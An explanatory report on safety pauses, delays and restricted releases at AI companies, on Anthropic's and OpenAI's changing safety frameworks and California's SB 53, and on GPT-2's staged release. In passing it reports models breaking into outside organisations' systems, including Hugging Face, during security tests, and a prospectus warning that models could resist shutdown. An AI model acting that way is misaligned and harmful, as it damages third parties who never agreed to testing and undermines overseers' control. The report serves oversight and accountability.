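# Safety pauses and staff dissent at AI companies, and how the companies describe them

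## What counts as a safety pause, and how a company's account of one can be checked

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that the company would start training its next model at least six weeks late, in January instead of November. He wrote that he wanted the time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour fits human values and intentions. According to the Associated Press report carried by WPXI, no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress by January did not satisfy the company.

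Companies that build the most capable AI systems have announced safety pauses since at least 2019, when OpenAI, later the maker of ChatGPT, held back the full version of its text-writing model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. These announcements became frequent in 2026, after several companies' models broke into outside computer systems. Some employees think their employers pause too rarely and too briefly, while some outsiders think the announcements are advertising. Either group could be right in some cases and not others, so a reader checking an announcement first has to find out exactly what the company stopped.

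### Where a company can stop

Training starts with pretraining, the largest stage, in which a model learns from a great deal of data. Pretraining produces the model weights, a set of learned numbers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, which is why Amodei is concerned about theft. A company can delay the start of pretraining, as Anthropic did, or stop a run in progress.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. At this stage, a company can drop some tasks and keep the rest. Anthropic paused its "higher-risk" training environments in 2026, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a Reuters story about the prospectus Anthropic filed that October before selling shares to the public.

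Once a model works, staff begin using it to write code and do research, including research on its successors. Scripps News reported that Anthropic now says it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on successors. Companies also test models while staff are using them, and by 2026 this testing had itself become a hazard. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, several of them during security tests. Anthropic suspended some of its pre-release security tests after such failures. Stopping a test is not clearly the cautious choice, because it removes the test's danger but also prevents the company from learning what the test would have shown.

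Release comes next, sometimes to chosen customers first and to everyone later. In September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra at this stage. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary hostile to Anthropic, says the company is holding back general release of some newer models until it has better misuse classifiers (separate systems that detect and block harmful requests or answers).

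Pausing one stage of work on a model does not stop the others. A model that the public cannot buy may still be in use inside the company that made it. Anthropic acknowledged in a statement to the news site Axios that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe. Business Today's *Stop training new models* summarises the statement.

### Pause, delay, restricted release

Headline writers tend to use "pause" for every kind of stop. The Reuters story describes Anthropic as both pausing and delaying its training, in consecutive paragraphs. It helps to distinguish three terms, because outsiders can check some of the acts they describe much more easily than others.

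A pause is a stop to work already under way, meant to be temporary. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI paused training for two weeks and added new security controls after its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Kahn, 2026). A pause leaves evidence, because computers go idle or switch to other jobs and many employees see it happen.

A delay occurs when a company starts or launches something later than it had planned. Anthropic's six weeks count as a delay, regardless of what headlines called them. The only evidence of a delay may be a changed date in a plan that outsiders never saw.

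In a restricted release, a company offers a model only to chosen customers, or offers it to the public with some abilities blocked. Anthropic did the first with Mythos, which was still closed to the public when Dean wrote in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* that it had "extraordinary hacking capabilities". A restricted release is the easiest of the three to confirm, since anyone can try to buy the product. It is harder for outsiders to tell whether the company restricted the model because of a danger or for another reason, such as a shortage of the chips needed to serve a very large model to everyone.

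### Who decides, and how staff object

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a paragraph in which Amodei wrote "We recently decided". The "we" could mean the chief executive, a committee or the board. Anthropic's prospectus is not much more definite about who decides on releases. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough and cannot guarantee that it will make them correctly.

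Formal power is easier to trace. Anthropic's founders, including Amodei, jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects directors who are to form a majority of the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi says the founders will largely remain in charge until enough of them leave, because they and the employees together have the votes to overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that a safety committee of its board would have authority to delay a release.

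Employees who disagree with a decision can object inside the company first, and sometimes that works. KTVU reported that OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns. An appeal to the board bypasses the executives but stays private unless someone discloses it.

Other routes are public from the start. In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Reece (2026) quotes its statement that industry and government "may need the option to buy time". Signing such a letter is not always an objection to one's employer. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic wrote on its blog that many of its employees and some of its senior leaders had signed a letter on pacing, apparently this one. Resignation is less ambiguous. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto credits Jacob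 Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September 2026 with doing much to bring safety concerns into the mainstream.

Staff can also speak to reporters anonymously. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, but a reader cannot tell how many of them had seen the models. Finally, staff can report to an authority. This can uncover the most, because an attorney general or a securities regulator can demand documents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most advanced models, protects employees with certain safety duties who report catastrophic dangers.

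### Where companies speak, and what a falsehood can cost them

Companies describe their pauses in system cards (the safety reports they publish with a model), blog posts, essays by executives, press statements, investor filings and testimony to legislators. US law treats these channels very differently.

The investor filing is the strongest evidence. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue the company over a materially false statement or misleading omission in its registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, without proving intent to deceive. A wilful falsehood in the filing is also a crime under the Act. Tech Trenches distrusts nearly everything else about Anthropic's delay, but it sees this legal risk as a reason to believe that the company did delay something, because the October prospectus had already mentioned the delay. Securities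 rules also constrain smaller announcements. When Anthropic announced that it had submitted a confidential draft of the filing, it published only a few sentences and cited the rule that governs such notices.

However, a prospectus has its own slant towards long lists of risks, because a company faces more legal danger from leaving a risk out than from including it. Nearly a third of Anthropic's 335 pages went to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, noted there that sprawling lists are common. The warning that models could "resist shutdown" is therefore weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks this is. By contrast, the statement that the company had delayed a training run is a factual claim about a past event.

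Blog posts, essays, press statements and system cards carry lighter penalties. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's general anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, can apply to any of them if they mislead investors, but an investor who sues must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, so an essay published eleven days later had shareholders among its readers. Vague self-praise rarely supports such a suit. The phrase "a higher standard of safety" is close to vague self-praise, but "from November to January" is a specific claim.

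SB 53 forbids the large developers it covers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, or about how they manage that risk, unless they make the statements in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The civil penalty is at most $1 million per violation, compared with Anthropic's revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

After the prospectus, testimony to Congress carries the most severe legal penalties for false statements. A knowingly false statement can be a crime, and it can be perjury if the witness is under oath. But executives mostly give legislators opinions and forecasts. Amodei's statement to the Senate in July 2023 that the scaling of open models was going down "a very dangerous path" would be hard to prosecute.

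A legal duty doesn't always produce the fullest account either. A safety framework is a company's written policy on which model abilities call for which safeguards. In another commentary, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a different one as its real policy. OpenAI has no public prospectus to compare with its blog posts. According to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, OpenAI plans to delay its listing until 2027.

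### Five claims in one announcement

A typical announcement bundles together five claims. Evidence that settles one of them may have no bearing on the rest.

1. The stop happened. For Anthropic's delay, as Tech Trenches observes, the company is the only source for both the old date and the new one. Useful evidence would be a dated plan from before the announcement, records of what the company's computers were doing, or the word of somebody inside. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post saw why the start date alone would not be enough: Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and have meant all along to spend those weeks on later stages of training. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle on so public a fake, which assumes that the people who know the schedule are willing to talk. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work in a company with access close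 to an employee's, could look at the plan themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit them, though thezvi reports that the access so far falls short of the promise, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, asked in Fortune for "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of ad hoc decisions.

2. The reason was safety. Internal messages from before the decision would be the best evidence. Failing those, one can compare what the company told different audiences and set the date beside its incidents, launches and fundraising. Tech Trenches does this for 2026, finds a launch or a financing event next to every warning, and admits that it cannot prove anyone timed them. The pattern is weak evidence in any case, because a company that launches so often will have one near almost any date. Judgements of character do not settle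 the matter either. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a strategy of "regulatory capture" through fear, that is, of scaring officials into rules that would suit his company. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, answered that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He may well be right, and a sincere executive can still hold back a particular model because it costs too much to run.

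3. The risk was as large as the company said. Test results that others can repeat bear on this, as do incident records and, where the company later releases the model, what happened next. Before release, outsiders depend on the access a company grants and on what it lets them print. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff, and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to Tech Trenches. The estimate is also one of speed, and a model can improve quickly without being dangerous. Staff testimony helps less than one might hope, since employees disagree: in Business Today's account some think the problems fixable and others want training to stop altogether.

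4. The company paid for it. Amodei wrote of "costly delays". Sales figures, rivals' launch dates and the number of people moved off other work could all test that. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, which those employees could confirm. Lateness is certainly expensive in principle, as over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old. But a late start to pretraining costs nothing in sales until the finished model reaches customers late, so the evidence will itself arrive late. The share price is a poor substitute. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, and index funds had to buy them that same day for unrelated reasons.

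5. Users gain, or at least lose nothing. Release records and price lists can confirm the second part. The delay leaves Anthropic's current models on sale, as Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes. Whether the models people do use have become safer or less useful is a question for outside tests, counts of wrongly refused requests, and surveys. The largest gains from some stops go to people who are not users at all. The organisations that Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's models broke into in 2026 had not agreed to take part in anyone's test, and no customer survey would reach them.

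## What the companies' written rules say about stopping

When a company writes down in advance when it will stop, outsiders can check whether it does. Amodei's six weeks are hard to check because Anthropic had withdrawn the most relevant promise nine months earlier, in February 2026. It had promised not to train or release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. It now promises to wait only if its competitors are far behind or are also taking strong precautions. OpenAI's rules also make allowance for what rivals do. Both companies publish their revisions, so readers can see what changed and when.

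### From a test result to a decision

Safety frameworks use if-then rules. If a model reaches a level of dangerous ability called a capability threshold, the framework requires stronger safeguards. For biological weapons, Anthropic's staff test what a new model knows about biology and how much it could help someone who wanted to do harm, then compare the results with the threshold. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the lower of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree.

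A model that reaches this threshold needs Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. These include misuse classifiers, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses in them, and protection against theft of the model weights. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the company goes ahead. They report their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Both bodies must approve it only when the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models would pose the risk anyway.

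Testing is the weakest step. In its post on version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Anthropic says it applied the stronger safeguards anyway in unclear cases, and it switched on ASL-3 in May 2025. That was the cautious choice, but the test results did not require it. If no test can settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, the decision depends on the judgement of people who have a product waiting to be released.

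### Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's scaling outran its ability to follow its safety procedures. The opening of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. But a note in that version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones.

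Anthropic had already loosened some details by that time. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It also published a review of its own compliance, which is on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). The company had finished its latest round of testing three days late. Some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one field could not establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses had done minimal harm to safety at most, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance. The lapses look small, but nobody outside the company had assessed them.

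In May 2025 Anthropic also narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop from stealing the model weights. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using the model, and that few employees could steal the weights. This reasoning may be sound, but Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month that it first had to meet it.

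Anthropic made a large change to its rules in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Two weeks earlier, it had announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and required more subjective judgement than it liked. The old rules were therefore about to become more demanding. Anthropic acknowledged the connection, writing that it was restructuring the policy before reaching the higher levels.

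Anthropic gave several reasons. It said that the ambiguous test results made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act, that politicians in Washington had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that one company alone might be unable to build some of the safeguards that the old policy implied. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic wrote that it could have made the higher levels easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose.

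Anthropic's central argument was that if one careful company paused while the rest went on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic conceded in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

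The news site Transformer headlined its February 2026 article *The end of voluntary pauses*. The commentator thezvi argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. In a companion post with the same title, thezvi called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time and readers have to trust the company to do what it thinks is right.

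The written exit clause gives Anthropic a partial defence, so it matters how people had understood the old promise. The LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* discusses the impression that Anthropic had made a commitment it could not later abandon, and accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One reader replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding and that he should hold the company to it. This is one man's recollection, but other people could confirm or deny the specific conversations. If he is right, staff presented the policy as more binding than its text.

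*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, confirms that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and turned some requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. It also points out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. The dropped commitment concerned stronger future models, which Anthropic itself says could do the most damage.

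### What would make Anthropic stop now

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026 but did not restore the old commitment. An appendix to version 3.4 lists two situations in which the company will delay development or release. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

In one situation, Anthropic has such a model or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the other, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model or is close to having one can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

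Neither promise covers the many situations between these two cases, such as when several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Safety advocates most fear a race in that situation, and it resembles the industry of 2026 more than either case in the appendix does. The promises also depend on what Anthropic knows about its rivals' unreleased models, which outsiders can hardly check. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances, and in April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. So the policy allows a voluntary six-week delay, but in many circumstances it would also allow no delay at all.

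The definition of the research threshold began to matter in November 2026. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double its former speed, meaning two years' normal progress in one year, and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the gains multiply to ninefold, and a year at double speed brings a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

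Anthropic had made this definition stricter in July. Under the revised version, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools speed up research enormously but other obstacles keep the overall pace level. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a securities filing of 10 November states that Anthropic has determined that it met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A company that only wanted to avoid its own rules would presumably have kept tightening the definition instead. Four days before the filing, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) had concluded from the METR report on Anthropic's pace that the company already seemed to be past the threshold.

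Anthropic says it has met its most important threshold, but the duties attached to that threshold may not have begun. Its promises to delay refer to a highly capable model that exists or is imminent. So does its promise of outside review for any heavily redacted risk report, the assessment of its models' dangers that it publishes every three to six months. In a system card dated the day before the filing, Zinner reports, Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two documents are compatible, since the card is about a single model and the filing is about the direction of the company's research.

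More changes are likely. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarises a TechCrunch story, says Anthropic is considering a revision to keep humans in control of how it develops its models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) says the company's list of safety goals now includes a policy on the pace of development, due in the month the delayed training run should start.

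Anthropic calls that list its Frontier Safety Roadmap, and treats the entries as public goals rather than firm commitments. The goals are at least specific enough that Anthropic could clearly miss them. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding weaknesses in its biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, based on its own comparison of its automated system with the outsiders' results.

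Amodei has also given a broader assurance that the company would stop if it could no longer build AI safely. thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain how he would know if this had happened. The old policy was an attempt to answer that question in advance.

### OpenAI's levels and its clause about rivals

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework rated the risk from each model as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI would release a model only if the risk that remained after safeguards was medium or lower, and it would stop developing a model if that risk was critical.

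The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" level if it could make existing routes to severe harm considerably easier, and the "Critical" level if it could open new ones. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing a model at the High level, and must also have them during development if the model reaches Critical, even if it never plans to sell the model. An internal safety group advises the company's leaders, who decide, and the board can reverse their decision.

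The levels now measure what a model can do, and a separate judgement covers whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes this as a stronger requirement to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Whether it is stronger depends on who judges what is sufficient. The 2023 limit was also a judgement, but readers could see which rating would block a release.

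The second version also contains a clause about competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had earlier ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. Experts were divided, and several praised OpenAI for publishing the update at all. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes a narrower permission, under which OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that the overall risk does not rise. OpenAI also promised to acknowledge any such adjustment publicly. This helps outsiders, because an unannounced adjustment would break the promise, and a leaked document could prove it. Under Anthropic's current promise, the duty to delay ends when the company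 stops believing that it is well ahead, and the company does not have to announce the change.

OpenAI had to apply the upper level, Critical, in August 2026, when it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) preliminary evidence that its coming model Astra might meet that threshold for cybersecurity. It confirmed the designation in September. Because that level requires safeguards during development, the framework gave OpenAI a written reason to hold back training as well as release.

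By then, the break-in at Hugging Face had exposed a weakness in the rules, because it happened during testing and involved a model that OpenAI had not put on sale. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted it had not been monitoring that model. The company announced that it would rewrite the framework, and it made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% more computing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that a significant number of projects would stay on hold until they met a tougher security standard. OpenAI was therefore writing part of the rule while it carried out the August pause, and anyone checking the pause against the framework needs to know which version was in force.

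### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also published frameworks. The table describes the versions of 2025.

| Company | Is there a rule to stop? | Who decides? | Is there a way out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | General release of a model at a dangerous level waits for an approved safety argument | An internal governance body | Google may make its own precautions depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
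| Meta | Meta stops development if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe and it cannot reduce the risk | Senior leaders | The rule does not apply if the model is not the only means |
| xAI | Release requires pass marks on chosen tests | The company's own staff | xAI sets the marks and can change them |

Meta's rule looks the strictest, since it covers development as well as release. But the word "uniquely" again makes the rule depend on competitors, because a model adds nothing unique if a rival's product can already do the same. xAI's rule is the easiest to check, but its standard is low. A model could pass one test of honesty while lying in almost half of the cases.

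### When a promise becomes a legal duty

Only concern for its reputation holds a company to a voluntary framework. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, changes this for companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that covers how they assess catastrophic risks, which thresholds they use and how they decide on safeguards. If a company breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty for that alone. Companies must also publish any material change to the framework, with their reasons, within 30 days, and issue a safety report with each new model.

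The law does not require the framework to contain a rule to stop, but it does require the company to follow whatever it has written. This gives lawyers a reason to prefer cautious wording to ambitious promises.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. The European Union's AI Act relies more on oversight by regulators than on public disclosure. It requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce large-scale risks and to report serious incidents. Developers that have signed the accompanying code of practice send their framework to the EU's AI Office and have to publish a summary only where necessary. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, far more than California can.

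With this kind of enforcement, it matters which document counts as the framework. The complaint that Anthropic wrote one framework for the law and keeps another for itself is correct as far as the documents go. Anthropic states in version 3.4 of its policy that the policy is voluntary and that it handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents. It explains that the policy covers the most extreme dangers, such as threats to human existence, while the law's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident.

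OpenAI also has separate legal and voluntary frameworks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers SB 53 and the European rules. It applies to released models, and to internal ones only in some cases, so the voluntary Preparedness Framework covers more of the development process.

None of this shows that either legal document is a sham. thezvi cites the two texts as a sign that companies could game any report the law might require. That is a good argument for independent audits, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic ignores the framework it filed. California's duty to comply applies most clearly to the legal document, while the promises to delay are in the voluntary one. If Anthropic broke those promises, the state might be unable to penalize the breach itself, but it could still use the law's ban on misleading statements, which is not limited to one document.

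Amodei no longer argues that publication is enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he describes transparency laws such as SB 53 as the right first step while the dangers were still uncertain. He now wants the government to require outside testing and to have the power to block the release of a dangerous model, as aviation regulators can with an unsafe aircraft.

The federal government has so far relied on a promise from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it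 is voluntary and that no court can enforce it. Scripps News reported that two months later Amodei went further than the accord and asked for risk assessments that also cover the models companies use only internally.

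## Models withheld and later released: comparing the warning with what followed

When OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019, it had no safety framework and so no threshold to measure the model against. The case is still useful because it is over, so the warning can be compared with what followed. OpenAI named the harms it feared, watched for them while it released the model in steps, and published the full version after nine months. The people credited on the first announcement include Amodei and Jack Clark, who both worked at OpenAI before Anthropic existed.

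### The warning and the four releases

GPT-2 can turn an opening sentence into a news story by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages, and the largest version has 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four ways to misuse such a model: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, mass-producing abusive or fake social media posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages.

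OpenAI released only a much smaller version and kept the full model's weights, training code and data private. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It expected that some researchers could build their own copy, and hoped to give the field time for discussion before many did. It also admitted that the model was unreliable. About half of its attempts were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit, and it could do badly on technical ones.

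In May 2019 OpenAI moved to a staged release, publishing weaker versions of the model first and stronger ones later. The table lists the four versions and the credibility scores that readers in a Cornell University survey gave to news text from three of them.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | no score published |
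| May | 355 million | about a quarter | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | about half | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | all | 6.91 |

OpenAI first gave the smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, so older articles have different numbers for the same models.

### What the model could do, and what people did with it

The warning combined a claim about the model's abilities with a claim about how people would use them. The claim about abilities held up fairly well. In August, OpenAI reported an early experiment by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell, in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had picked the best samples, which made the model look more capable, but a propagandist would also pick the best ones.

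The survey behind the November scores replaced this human selection with software that screened out obvious faults. Readers still found the text fairly credible, and many who noticed a mistake explained it away because the story seemed plausible. OpenAI wrote that the small gain from 6.72 to 6.91 made it more inclined to release the largest model. That is a fair reason once the 774-million-parameter version is public, but a staged release makes each step look small because the company compares each new version with the previous release rather than with releasing nothing.

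Other researchers showed that some of the misuses were feasible. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the experiment, describes how Adelani and colleagues further trained the smallest GPT-2 to write convincing fake Yelp and Amazon reviews. OpenAI had published that version on the first day. Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 models on manifestos and speeches from four ideologies, and the models produced propaganda that mostly matched the ideology each had been trained on.

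Detection was harder than the accuracy figures make it look. A simple detector could tell the smallest model's text from human writing 88% of the time, but the largest model's only 74% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's best detector reached about 95% on the largest model. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them written by a machine, and this detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would catch 9,500 of the machine's posts but also flag 49,500 that people wrote, so about five in six of its flags would be wrong. OpenAI estimated that a detector in real use would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time.

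Later evidence gave much less support to the claim about people's behaviour. OpenAI's staff monitored public websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, a few of them with explicit plans, but no sign that anyone was writing the code to do it. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and those involved seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues think press coverage of the announcement had attracted them. If so, the warning produced some of the interest in misuse. In November OpenAI concluded that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

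By the end of 2019, researchers had shown that GPT-2 could write believable fake news, fake reviews and propaganda, but OpenAI had not found anyone using it for these purposes. OpenAI said that criminal groups and governments were much harder to observe, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

### Copies by other people

Withholding GPT-2 did not stop others from reproducing it. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, though nobody had yet published a full-size version. Two master's students at Brown University soon did. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports that the students had no earlier experience with language models and needed about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and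 the University of Washington. Their copy predicted text about as well as the original on most tests, and they put its weights online before OpenAI released its own full-size model.

From August 2019, anyone who wanted a model like the full GPT-2 could get one. OpenAI acknowledged in November that other developers had released even larger models since then. It said it had kept to its original plan to give the field "a test case of a full staged release". Its partners were still studying the largest model during those months, but by OpenAI's own account the last part of the delay was largely meant to demonstrate a staged release.

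Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model the same size as OpenAI's GPT-2 and announced that he would publish it in defiance of the company, according to a look back at 2019 by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. He changed his mind after talking with OpenAI and other researchers. In his *Addendum*, he wrote that releasing his model would not have had the impact of the original but would have undermined his message. OpenAI could not stop him, so his decision is some evidence that persuasion can work. It is weaker evidence that harm was prevented, because his model was apparently not as good as OpenAI's.

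A model's weights can also leak before the company plans to publish them. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion through its own servers first and publish the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the first release, which left the company less than two weeks for any lessons it hoped to learn before they became public.

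### Publicity or a precedent

Many researchers thought from the start that OpenAI wanted attention. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academic language researchers had reacted mostly with hostility. VentureBeat named François Chollet, the creator of a popular machine learning library, among those who called the limited release a fear-mongering publicity stunt.

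The critics' best evidence was how OpenAI had handled the press. According to EFF, a digital rights group, a few journalists had access to the full model before OpenAI published the research. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that he knew of no researchers who had been given the same access. Headlines then presented GPT-2 as too dangerous to release. A commentator in The Next Web accused OpenAI of manipulating the press, intentionally or not, by mixing news about one model with a general argument about publishing. OpenAI replied that it had never claimed to know that GPT-2 was dangerous. It said it had not been sure the model was safe, and that its concern was with text generators in general.

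This reply matches the original announcement, which was far more cautious than the headlines. But the critics also had a technical argument that did not depend on anyone's motives. *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*, a February 2019 post on the blog Approximately Correct, described GPT-2 as good mainstream work that dozens of equally strong laboratories might match within a month or two. If so, withholding it would achieve almost nothing. The Brown students took longer than that to publish their copy, so the post's timeline was too short, but its prediction that the method would spread was correct.

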